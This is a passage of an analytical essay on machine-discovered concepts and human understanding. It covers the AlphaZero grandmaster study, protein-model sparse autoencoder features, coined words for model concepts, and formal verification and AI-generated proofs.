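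A high score shows that the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, but people may still have thought of it. A grandmaster may know an idea and avoid it because it is too risky to work out under time pressure. The two sets of games also overlap heavily. In one of the layers searched, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and human games spanned 7,857, a difference of about 5%.

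### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
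| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same study, gives the fourth grandmaster a final score of 44%, which would be 7 of 16. The 6-point gain printed in the journal fits 7 of 16 better than 7 of 15. According to the journal version, each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but this total appears to count the middle-phase puzzles twice. Each score is based on only 12 to 16 puzzles.

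One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for one concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In one of these puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero moved it further, to a square where Black could attack it by advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened Black's king. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight, a trade that would have lost if the pawn had not advanced.

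In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move and later sacrifices the pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive aims, often by improving the placement of one's pieces. They acknowledge that what the examples have in common may not be immediately clear. A player could not work out either move from the description alone.

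The grandmasters' scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues suggest that where scores did not rise, some puzzles may have been harder than others, some concepts may be harder to teach, and players may have overthought their answers. Chance could explain the gains as well as the failures. If a player learned nothing and had an even chance of solving every puzzle, their score out of four would change by two or more about 29% of the time.

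The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but it must be at least 0.3, because every change is a whole number of puzzles and the eight rises, three ties and two falls add up to 11. The gain is therefore less than three standard errors above zero, rather than seven. This is still some evidence of improvement, but it is much weaker than the reported error suggests.

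It is also unclear what caused the improvement. The researchers divided the puzzles at random between the first and last phases, but every grandmaster had a lesson before the last phase, each on different concepts, and the journal article describes no control group. Schut and colleagues note that the lesson may simply have encouraged players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves, though they think this would affect such experienced players less.

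The researchers could have tested this the way they tested the student network, by showing some players AlphaZero's solutions to randomly chosen positions. The grandmasters' first scores can't serve as the comparison Michie's ultra-strong criterion requires, because the players had not yet studied anything.

### What a learner can check

The concept vector is an exact definition, since anyone with access to AlphaZero can calculate whether *v* · *z* is higher along one line of play than along another. But each entry in *z* is the result of a long calculation inside the network, so expanding the definition produces thousands of terms that have meaning only inside the network. The grandmasters learned from puzzles because nobody had a better way to explain what the vector meant.

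In the fictitious chemistry experiment, a student who gave a wrong answer could check the written rules to find the step where the mistake occurred. The rules also defined exactly which cases they covered.

A grandmaster who gives a wrong answer can check it against AlphaZero's move by playing out both lines, which is easier in chess than in most domains. But this tests the move rather than the concept behind it. A player might find the right move for an unrelated reason, or apply the concept correctly and then miscalculate.

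Examples also don't establish exactly where a concept applies. Suppose a player has formed an idea that leads to AlphaZero's move in 80% of the positions where the concept applies. The player would still get all four test puzzles right about 41% of the time, and might reasonably conclude that the idea was correct. More puzzles would help, since the chance of getting all 20 right is only about 1%. But the puzzles would also have to include positions where the concept doesn't apply, or the player wouldn't learn to recognize them.

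On the other hand, a learner can pick up a great deal from an example without being able to state what they learned. Chess players have long studied puzzles by theme, and the grandmasters could draw on years of such training. They called AlphaZero's ideas "something new" and "not natural", but also "clever". A written rule covering the same positions might be too long for any player to apply during a game.

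### Features without labels in protein networks

Biologists can extract thousands of concepts at once from protein language models, whereas chess concepts came out of AlphaZero one at a time, each from its own optimization problem. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models learn by predicting hidden amino acids in the chain. They pick up regularities in how proteins fold and what they do, many of which biologists have never catalogued. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the curated database of short functional patterns held only about 350 in 2025.

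Networks store concepts in overlapping mixtures of units, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate them. It rewrites the model's activity *x* at each amino acid as

*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) *d*<sub>*i*</sub>

where *b* is a constant, each *d*<sub>*i*</sub> is a fixed direction, and *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) is how strongly that direction is present. Training penalizes both errors in the copy and the total of the *f*<sub>*i*</sub>, so only a few are above zero at any one amino acid. Researchers call each direction, together with its strength, a feature. They hope that every feature stands for one concept.

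*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) applied this method to a small version of the protein model ESM-2, extracting 10,240 features from the 320 units in each layer. It compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a reviewed database of proteins. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched a known concept, compared with at most 46 individual units. Shuffling the model's weights eliminated the matches with biological concepts, so those matches reflect something the model had learned.

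Across the layers, Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of the features. It would be wrong to conclude that the other 80% are new to biology. Simon and Zou identified some of them in two ways:

- **By their neighbours.** They grouped features whose directions were similar. One group had no Swiss-Prot labels, but the proteins that activated it were glycosyltransferases, a known family of enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules.
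- **With a language model.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet received information about 40 proteins that activated a feature to different degrees, and wrote a description of what they shared. One feature turned out to detect a hexapeptide beta helix, a known structure that Swiss-Prot does not annotate.

To check the descriptions, Simon and Zou had Claude use them to predict how strongly other proteins would activate each feature. Over 1,200 features, the median correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.72. This is better evidence than a plausible name alone, but Claude also received database information about the new proteins and predicted only the highest activation in each one. The test therefore doesn't show whether a description identifies the right amino acids, or whether a biologist could use it.

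Swiss-Prot also lacks some labels. One feature responds to a single amino acid in a pattern known as the Nudix box. Only one of the proteins that strongly activated it had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, and a second database, InterPro, confirmed that this protein has the pattern too. A feature can therefore be more accurate than the labels used to judge it. Another feature pointed to unlabelled places where a protein may bind a sugar compound, but Simon and Zou say this needs further work to confirm.

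In these examples, people explained an unlabelled feature with a concept biologists already had. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* comes closer to a new concept. Nanobodies are small antibody fragments. Some features associated with heat-resistant nanobodies responded to amino acids that nobody had identified as stabilizing, while others responded to chemical bonds whose effect was already known. Specialists had to interpret the features by hand, but they could state the result in ordinary terms, as a list of positions in the chain that might affect stability. A laboratory could test each position by changing the amino acid there.

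### How many features have no label

The number of unlabelled features depends heavily on what counts as a label. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, studied the same small version of ESM-2. InterPro labels that apply to whole proteins covered about 56% of the features. The researchers then added labels for individual amino acids, recurring sequences, positions in the chain and local shape. For shape, they took 44 measurements around each amino acid, such as how sharply the chain bends, and trained a classifier to predict from these where a feature would be active. With all the methods together, they annotated 87% to 95% of the features in each of the three layers they report.

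An annotation counted if it predicted a feature's activity better than chance, which is a low standard. On the scale used, a perfect prediction scores 1 and a random one about 0.01. Depending on the layer, between 82% and 95% of the features with a shape annotation scored below 0.3. The shape annotation also comes from a classifier with 44 inputs, so a biologist would still have to find out which shape it describes.

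*RumiFold* (2026), which describes a language model that folds proteins, uses a stricter rule. A feature receives a label only if it predicts a known concept in unseen proteins better than an untrained set of features of the same size does. Under this rule, 13.7% of the features in one version of the model have labels, compared with 1.1% in the untrained set. By contrast, *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that a team of GPT-5 agents wrote biological descriptions for all 16,384 features.

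| Source | What counts as a label | Features labelled |
|---|---|---|
| *RumiFold* | Predicts a known concept better than untrained features do | 13.7% |
| Simon and Zou | Matches a Swiss-Prot concept | Under 20% |
| Setlur and colleagues | A whole-protein label does better than chance | About 56% |
| Setlur and colleagues | Any of their methods does better than chance | 87–95% |
| *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* | A language model wrote a description | 100% |

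These figures come from different models and databases, but the rules differ enough to explain most of the range. None of the figures is a count of new concepts, because a feature without a label may be new, or it may reflect a gap in the database, a fragment of a known concept or an accident of training. Even labeled features may be poorly understood. LILO's language model also named every function, including those it had misread.

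An accurate label can still leave out most of what a feature does. Setlur and colleagues found four features with the same InterPro label, "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", but each responds to a different part of that domain. Someone who read only the label would take them for duplicates.

One can also count how many known concepts have a matching feature in a network. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that features from a large version of ESM-2 captured 233 of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts, while those from the small version captured 72 or 95, depending on the type of autoencoder. The larger model thus shares more concepts with biologists, which is consistent with Olah's curve for models that have not yet overtaken people. But this count does not cover features that match none of the 476 concepts.

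*ProtSAE* (2025) avoids many unlabelled features by using known annotations during training, so that the features align with concepts biologists already have. This helps in checking whether a model represents a particular concept. It is less suitable for finding new concepts, because training rewards features for resembling known ones.

### Whether the network uses a feature

Because a feature is only part of an approximate copy of a network's activity, researchers have to check whether the network relies on it. They can do this by changing the feature's strength and seeing what happens. Simon and Zou tested features that respond to glycine, an amino acid, when it occurs at every third position, as it does in collagen. When they strengthened these features at a single glycine, the model gave a higher probability to glycine three positions later, where they had hidden the amino acid. Strengthening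 features that respond to glycine in general had no such effect on other positions.

This experiment supports reading the features as "glycine every third place", and it could have failed. Researchers can run a similar experiment on a feature nobody has named, but they still have to know which change in the output to look for. Simon and Zou chose glycine because the pattern was simple enough to measure. *RumiFold* includes no such tests and presents its labels only as descriptions.

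Understanding features one at a time may also not be enough. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examined the whole set of features that a text activates in a language model. When the researchers changed a text's meaning in a controlled way, the change in the set did not match the change in meaning as people would judge it. This suggests that people cannot count on combining features as simply as they combine a library's definitions to work out what a program does.

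### New words for a model's concepts

If a concept matches nothing that people already know, any familiar name for it will be partly wrong. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words for such concepts. They give the example of a "sentiment neuron", a single unit that OpenAI found in a language model and that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. They prefer to call its concept "sentiment<sub>M</sub>", with M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from the human concept in ways nobody has yet worked out. McDermott's G0034 served the same purpose, but people could also use a coined word in sentences and combine it with other words.

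One objection is that existing language is sufficient, because people can describe anything with enough words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that long descriptions make communication difficult. Without the word "house", people would have to explain the idea every time, and could not form words such as "houseboat". The same argument supports adding a function to a library. It explains why a word is convenient once people understand the concept, but not how they come to understand it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept this, and add that a new word is most likely to succeed when the concept is just beyond what its users already know.

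Another objection is that the problem will disappear as models improve and their concepts become more like ours. The reply is that the difference will probably grow in systems that outperform people. AlphaZero gives this some support, though its games differed only modestly from human ones.

One method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers. Training adjusts the new word's list until prompts containing the word produce the desired kind of response, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

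Most of their first experiments taught human concepts to a machine. When they asked Google's Gemma model to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always picked 5 or 7. It had only about a 20% chance of finding a hidden number even after 100 guesses, while random guessing would have a 69% chance after ten guesses. A new word trained to mean "different from before" made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

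One experiment went in the other direction. Gemma scored its own answers to various requests, and the researchers trained a word, "good<sub>M</sub>", on the contrast between its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they then asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not good<sub>M</sub>", Gemma refused, citing possibly hazardous ingredients. People could learn from this that Gemma gives refusals low scores, which the researchers confirmed. But the word had a small effect. Over 50 samples, Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 for its "extremely good<sub>M</sub>" answers and 3.2 for its "extremely not good<sub>M</sub>" answers. As in the chess study, people had to infer the concept from examples.

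### Explanations that work only for machines

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked whether the language model Gemma could explain a new word. They trained a word for each of seven simple concepts, such as short answers, flattering answers and wrong answers. On average, a new word closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual responses and the training examples. They then asked Gemma what each word meant. To test an explanation, they put it in the prompt in place of the word and measured whether Gemma still behaved the same way.

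Long explanations, which a stronger model summarized from Gemma's answers to twelve questions, closed 83% of the gap, while Gemma's most common one-word synonyms closed only 25%. Some synonyms worked even though no person would have chosen them. Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's responses from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4.

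Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms". They show that an explanation can pass this test and still mean nothing to a person, because only a model reads it. Agreement between two models doesn't show that a person would understand the explanation either, since "lack" worked for both.

An explanation can also score well on this test by adding to the word's meaning. The summary for "wrong answers" included instructions to reply with random words or strings of characters, misspell words and leave sentences unfinished. It produced a larger change than the trained word itself, 127% of the gap against 103%. But the measure scored only how wrong the answers were, so it could not show whether random characters and misspellings were part of the trained word's meaning for Gemma. Comparing full responses to the word with full responses to its explanation would be more informative.

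The study's concept furthest from ordinary language was "likely", which described answers that Gemini would give a higher probability than a reference answer. People can understand that definition but can't easily tell by looking whether an answer fits it. When the prompt contained the new word, 67% of Gemma's answers had this property, compared with 28% when it contained five examples instead. Someone could therefore rely on the word to get such answers without being able to recognize one.

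These experiments measured how models responded, not whether people had learned a new concept, and they began with concepts the researchers had chosen. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) suggests a way to find candidate concepts that people did not choose. It treats a concept as a set of inputs, which lets researchers measure how far a network's set differs from a human one, and it proposes new words for sets that human vocabulary does not name. A feature's set might contain every amino acid that activates it. The new word would then have a precise meaning, but people using it would still have only a long list of cases, with no stated rule.

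### Comparing definitions with examples

None of the experiments described so far gave the same readers both a symbolic and a neural account of one unfamiliar domain. Comparing separate studies can't replace such an experiment. The chemistry students and the grandmasters, for example, differed in expertise and subject as well as the kind of lesson they received.

A direct comparison could use an invented subject with meaningless names, so that nobody could rely on recognizing familiar concepts. Researchers would train a library learner and a neural network on the same data until both predicted equally well. One group of readers would study the library's definitions, and another would study cases selected with concept vectors from the network. A third group, which the chess study lacked, would study the same number of cases selected at random. All three groups would have the same amount of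 time and answer the same new questions. Each reader could then study a second subject with a different type of material, to account for differences between people.

The result would depend on the subject. If the data came from a rule with four short clauses, the library learner could recover the rule, and its readers would have an obvious advantage. If the pattern depended a little on each of hundreds of measurements, the library's definition might be too long to use, and selected examples might teach people more. A fair test would need several subjects, from ones with short rules to ones where no short rule predicts well.

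## What a written definition allows when nobody understands it

People can use a written definition without learning anything from it. They can run it, have a machine check it, replace a part with a better one, and search for inputs on which it fails. None of this requires the names in the definition to mean anything to a reader. In a domain that nobody understands, a symbolic abstraction could therefore have an advantage over a neural network even if well-chosen examples taught people just as much.

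### Running and checking

The system that Gauthier and colleagues built to write programs for integer sequences checks them only by comparing numbers. The checker runs each candidate program and follows its output through a tree of all the sequences in the encyclopedia, in which sequences that begin alike share a branch. It stops when the output leaves the tree. If a program misses its target but reproduces a different sequence, the system keeps it as a program for that sequence. In the run with local macros, the system unfolds the macros before checking, so a fragment with no meaning by itself doesn't interfere with the check.

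Gauthier and colleagues argue in their conclusion that their approach would not work without programs, because a network that had to predict the next 100 terms of every sequence directly would be "practically unusable". A program can produce as many terms as anyone has time to compute, and it can be used as part of other programs.

A trained network is an exact calculation too, and anyone who has its weights can run it. Rounding can make its output differ slightly between machines, but engineers can prevent this by fixing the order of the additions, which makes it somewhat slower. Behavior outside the training data matters more. A loop applies the same steps to the millionth term as to the tenth, while networks trained to add short numbers have often failed on longer ones. A program can still be wrong, and it will then give the same wrong answer on every run. About a fifth of the fastest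 programs for integer sequences gave wrong values for later terms.

Testing on examples works equally well for programs and networks, but proving something about every input is usually easier with a program. One of the programs for the primes looked for divisors up to *N*/16 + 4, and a single line of algebra shows that this limit is high enough for every *N*. Software with no definition of a prime could have confirmed that line.

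Researchers can also prove things about networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford built a tool called Reluplex and applied it to experimental networks that advise pilots how to avoid a collision. One property they checked concerned the advice given when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Each network had 300 units that could be on or off, giving up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, but Reluplex could rule out most of them in groups. Later tools can handle much larger networks, but they usually prove only that small changes to a chosen input do not change the answer.

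Proofs about programs can also take a lot of work. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the core of an operating system called seL4 met its specification. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code and took about 20 person-years. No general method exists for some questions, such as whether a given program will ever finish, so Gauthier and colleagues had to cut programs off after a set amount of computing.

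### Isolating and replacing a part

A library function connects to the rest of a program through its inputs and its output, so a person can run it alone on any input or replace its definition with a faster one. After a replacement, every program that calls the function will use the new version. The replacement is safe if both versions always give the same output for the same input, whatever the function is for.

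The integer-sequence system made such replacements without names. One of its programs for the primes had 25 symbols and took 515,990 units of computing time. The system later found a program that took 98,390 units and another with only 23 symbols. These two replaced the old program in the training material. Over the following rounds, the system gradually rewrote longer programs that contained the old one, whereas a shared library would have needed only one edit.

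The same convenience can spread mistakes. LILO's faulty colour filter, for example, passed its error on to another function that called it. Correcting the filter would correct both functions, but it would break any program that had come to depend on the faulty output. Someone who didn't understand the library would discover this only by rerunning the tests.

One can swap a whole network for another that accepts the same inputs, but changing a single piece of what a network has learned is harder. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues edited the weights of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit worked on many rephrased questions, but the following year Roi Cohen and colleagues found that such edits often failed to carry over to related facts. For example, a model edited to place the tower in Rome might still give directions to it from the Louvre. Because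 concepts overlap inside a network, an edit can also alter facts that nobody meant to change.

### Searching for failures

Networks have an advantage over programs when people search for inputs that cause mistakes. A network's output usually changes smoothly with its input, so people can calculate which small change would affect the answer most. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues used this to alter photographs so slightly that people saw no difference, yet a network misclassified them. Most programs don't allow this calculation, because an "if" switches abruptly from one behaviour to another. But a tool can analyse the condition in the "if" and solve for an input that triggers it. For a small program, it can sometimes prove that no input causes a failure.

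A search can find a weakness in a network even when nobody understands the network. In a 2023 paper, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any person. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Human experts then studied those games and understood the failure well enough to beat KataGo without a computer's help, though they did not understand the network.

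Every search for failures needs a way to recognize one. In Go, the rules determine who has lost. A search would quickly find that the programs that used Fermat's test misclassified 341 as prime, but only because people have a definition of a prime that is separate from the test. If a machine invents a concept that no one else has defined, it's unclear what would count as a wrong answer, and the search can only look for disagreements with recorded data or with another program.

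### The Robbins conjecture

Formal mathematical proofs are the clearest example of something that can be checked without being understood. Each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a short program can confirm that it does, even if no mathematician understands the intermediate results, or lemmas.

In the 1930s Herbert Robbins conjectured that three short laws are enough to derive all of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of the laws state that the order and grouping of terms joined by "or" make no difference. The third is

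*n*(*n*(*x* ∨ *y*) ∨ *n*(*x* ∨ *n*(*y*))) = *x*

where ∨ means "or" and *n* means "not". One can see that it holds by treating *x* and *y* as regions. The first part, *n*(*x* ∨ *y*), is everything outside both regions, and *n*(*x* ∨ *n*(*y*)) is the part of *y* outside *x*. Together they make up everything outside *x*, so the outer "not" returns *x*. The hard part was to go the other way and derive the rest of Boolean algebra from these laws. Nobody managed it for about 60 years, although Alfred Tarski and others worked on the problem.

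In October 1996 EQP, a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, found a proof after about eight days of computing. Steve Winker had already shown that it would be enough to prove that two elements with a simple property exist. One version of that property is *c* ∨ *d* = *c*. This is trivial in ordinary logic, since "*c* or *c*" is just *c*, but it is far from obvious in Robbins's system. EQP's proof is fairly short, but many of its equations are deeply nested combinations of "or" and "not" with no evident purpose.

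Mathematicians spent years making EQP's proof readable. Bernd Dahn published a revised version in 1998. Louis Kauffman rewrote the proof in 2001 with boxes in place of the "not" signs, which made it easier to see which parts of an expression matched. In 2003 Allen Mann wrote out a complete proof, including the results that EQP had relied on. The proof had already been checked, so anyone could use the theorem while this work went on.

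### A short axiom with a long proof

Stephen Wolfram found an even shorter basis for Boolean algebra in 2000, a single axiom:

((*p* · *q*) · *r*) · (*p* · ((*p* · *r*) · *p*)) = *r*

The dot stands for Nand, which is false only when both inputs are true. If *p*, *q* and *r* are all true, the left half of the formula is true and the right half is false, so the whole is true, like *r*. A reader can check the other seven combinations in a few minutes. Wolfram used an automated theorem prover to show that the axiom yields all of Boolean algebra, and searched the alternatives to show that no shorter axiom does.

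In *Who Can Understand the Proof?*, an essay from January 2025, Wolfram returned to the proof and tried to understand it. Even deriving *p* · *q* = *q* · *p* (order makes no difference) from the axiom requires a long chain of lemmas. He looked at which lemmas the proof used most, how complicated they were and whether they matched known theorems. Most were not results a mathematician would recognize or choose to name, and he did not find an explanation that a person could retell.

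Every reader of this proof can understand the basic symbol, and a computer can confirm every step, but readers lack familiar intermediate results. Shorter axioms are also not always better. Wolfram's axiom is the shortest possible, but the ordinary laws of logic follow in far fewer steps from longer, more familiar sets of axioms. A library learner that minimizes description length could face a similar trade-off, because its measure leaves out the length of the argument that shows what the definitions do.

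### The proofs of 2026

AI systems have since proved theorems far faster than people can read the proofs. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. Aaronson (2026) reported the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that some came with certificates in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. As far as he could tell, people outside OpenAI understood almost none of the proofs at that point.

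One of the certified results was the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for much of her career, said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". Proofs in this field use codes to represent a choice in a form that can be tested with a few random checks. The well-known "long code" records the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the choice, so a choice among three options takes eight answers. Moshkovitz, who called the new construction "some alien craziness", did not recognize the long code or its shorter relative in it.

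This is the clearest example so far of an abstraction that a machine invented and experts did not recognize, but a computer could check. It's weak evidence about how hard the code is to learn, because Moshkovitz had spent only an evening with the paper, which she considered so badly written that nobody could read it without AI. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model what the code's test guaranteed, it had to combine claims from all over the paper. She also thought a proof using a more natural code might exist. Some of the difficulty could therefore come from the writing or the choice of proof.

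Another result from the release was easier to summarize. Mathematicians had known since 2018 that at least five colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. That proof used a network of 1,581 points, later reduced to 509, that cannot be coloured this way with four colours. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, expected a proof that five colours are not enough to use a larger network. The new proof instead shows that any valid colouring with five colours would imply a "weak measurable" one, and that no weak measurable colouring with five colours exists. Measurable colourings, in which each colour's region has a well-defined area, were an established idea, but Gasarch considered it new to use a weak version to prove something about all colourings. He gave this outline five days after the release.

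*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) describes in more detail how people digested a machine's proof. One of its problems, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps for *n* numbers, and many researchers had assumed that no substantially faster method existed. An internal Anthropic model found one while trying to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. It wrote 16 million tokens, or word fragments, in a session with no human input. The published version of the method takes about *n*<sup>1.9992</sup> steps.

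Fast methods for multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers, apply a small identity repeatedly to split the problem into a tree of ever smaller multiplications. The new algorithm needs only some entries of the final table, so it skips every branch that contributes to none of them. Both the identity and the method for applying it date from the early 1980s, so the breakthrough required the right combination of existing ideas but no new concept. Vassilevska Williams and a student, Shyan Akmal, had already tried the approach on other identities without success. When she later gave two public Claude models her and Akmal's 2023 notes, along with Coppersmith's 1982 paper on the method, each disproved a set of related conjectures in less than half an hour. Without the notes, neither managed it in three attempts.

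Even so, two specialists, Alman and Vassilevska Williams, needed several weeks to explain the proof. Anthropic shared it with them in September, and they posted their paper on 5 October. The model had reinvented results that it could have cited and had used more algebra than it needed. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified the argument, avoided technical language where they could, and left out some slightly faster algorithms that were much more complicated. They also replaced one of the model's steps with known reductions, which are methods for turning one problem into another. These reductions extended the improvement to dozens of other problems. Researchers had devised most of these reductions to show that the problems were hard, but a reduction is also a procedure that can be run, so it could be used to solve the problems faster.

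Anthropic had the main results checked in Lean only after the authors had finished writing. OpenAI reversed this order for local smoothing, a 1991 conjecture about how sharply waves can focus. According to its October 2026 post *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, its models found a proof on 18 October and a Lean version was ready the next day. OpenAI published both a week later. A formal check can now take a day, compared with years for seL4, so explaining a proof is now the slower part.

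People still did some of the checking themselves in November, when Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. The problem is to connect all the points in a network using links with the smallest total weight, and the best earlier method without randomness was slightly slower than linear time. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

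The same post shows that a reader can recognize parts of a proof before fully understanding it. Anthropic and OpenAI had each just proved the conjecture VP ≠ VNP, which concerns the limits of calculation with addition and multiplication. The next day Aaronson could see that both proofs compressed the problem in some highly complicated way and then used diagonalization, which he called "the oldest trick in the book". He could not yet explain how they got around one of the obstacles that had stopped earlier attempts.

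A checker also doesn't show which parts of a proof are important. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that a later OpenAI paper on multiplying matrices contained an intermediate result that solved another problem, open since the 1970s. That problem concerned how large a circuit must be to decide whether all the items in a list are different. Nobody at OpenAI noticed until two outside mathematicians read the proof. They could use the result on its own because it was written as a separate statement, but they had to know the problem's history to see that it mattered.

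### The argument from verification

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that people can rely on code without understanding it. An AI system would write a program together with a proof that the program meets a given specification. People wouldn't need to understand the proof either, because they would run it through a checker short enough for experts to inspect thoroughly. If a neural network had learned something useful, another system would extract it as code and prove that the code was safe.

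The 2026 proofs support part of this argument. The Unique Games proof was just as valid on the evening when Moshkovitz found it unreadable. Similarly, a proof could establish that programs built from a machine's library always meet a certain condition, even if the library contained a thousand functions that nobody recognized.

Someone must still understand the condition. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Most people would notice the omission because they know what sorting is for. Similarly, one could prove that LILO's colour filter returns only objects from the original list, but that proof would not reveal that the filter returns a blue cube when asked for green ones.

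Mathematicians who state a theorem in Lean have to check that it matches the theorem they meant to prove. Aaronson is impatient with people who seize on small differences between the two. That is reasonable for a famous conjecture, because many experts can compare the statements, but an unfamiliar domain may have no agreed statement to compare the Lean version with.

How serious the objection is depends on where the unfamiliar symbols are. The collision-avoidance networks take in distances and speeds and output advice to the pilot, so people can state what they want in those terms even if they understand nothing in between. The same would be true of a library whose invented functions link ordinary measurements to ordinary results. By contrast, a computer could prove that the third of the variables a neural network found for the double pendulum always stays below 2, but nobody would know whether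 that was desirable.

People can specify some useful properties of a program without understanding its domain. They can require it to finish within a second, use no more than a certain amount of memory, or agree with a slower version on every input. These guarantees don't establish that the slower version was right. In a related objection, Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that a proof about events in the physical world depends on a model of that world, and that nobody has an accurate enough model for many of the dangers people most want to exclude.

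### Symbolic models as large as networks

Written definitions may also lose their advantages when they are as large as a powerful neural network. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton argued that no type of model is inherently readable. A very long list of rules or a very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a small network. Simple models may also need heavily processed inputs to match a network's accuracy, leaving a short formula with obscure variables. The chess trees that Shapiro grew with ID3 support Lipton's argument, because they were opaque even though every question in them was clear.

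*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 online post by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, took the argument further. The writer argues that any system with the same abilities as a neural network would probably be at least as hard to understand, in response to critics who often complain that networks are huge tables of numbers no one can understand. The writer adds that networks have a simple, uniform structure, so a method for studying one often works on others, while every large hand-written or evolved program might be complicated in its own way.

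A library could be unreadable just because of its size. If it had a million functions and each took ten minutes to understand, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 83 years to get through it, and would have forgotten most of it by the end.

One reply is that a small model can sometimes be as accurate as a large one. Cynthia Rudin made this case in 2019 with data on whether people were arrested again within two years. A rule with three conditions, based on age, sex and the number of earlier offences, was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that can use more than a hundred items of information. This is a strong counterexample for data that fits in a table with meaningful columns, but it provides little evidence about images or language, where nobody has found short rules that are nearly as accurate as a network.

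Another reply is that a programmer can correct one function without reading the whole of a large program, by looking only at that function, the ones it calls and the programs that depend on it. This works only if the parts are reasonably independent, and compression can make them less so. A library learner compresses the most by using each function in as many places as possible, so a change to a widely used function may affect thousands of programs. A person might prefer to keep two similar functions separate so that one can be changed without the other, even though this makes the library longer.

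Nobody has written a program that matches a large language model, so comparing the two at equal power remains hypothetical. On a small scale, Eric Michaud, Isaac Liao and colleagues, including Tegmark, tried in 2024 to turn trained networks into code. They used 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers, and their method produced a working Python program for 32. For the other 30, it is unclear whether the networks had learned something that no short program could express or the method had failed to find one.
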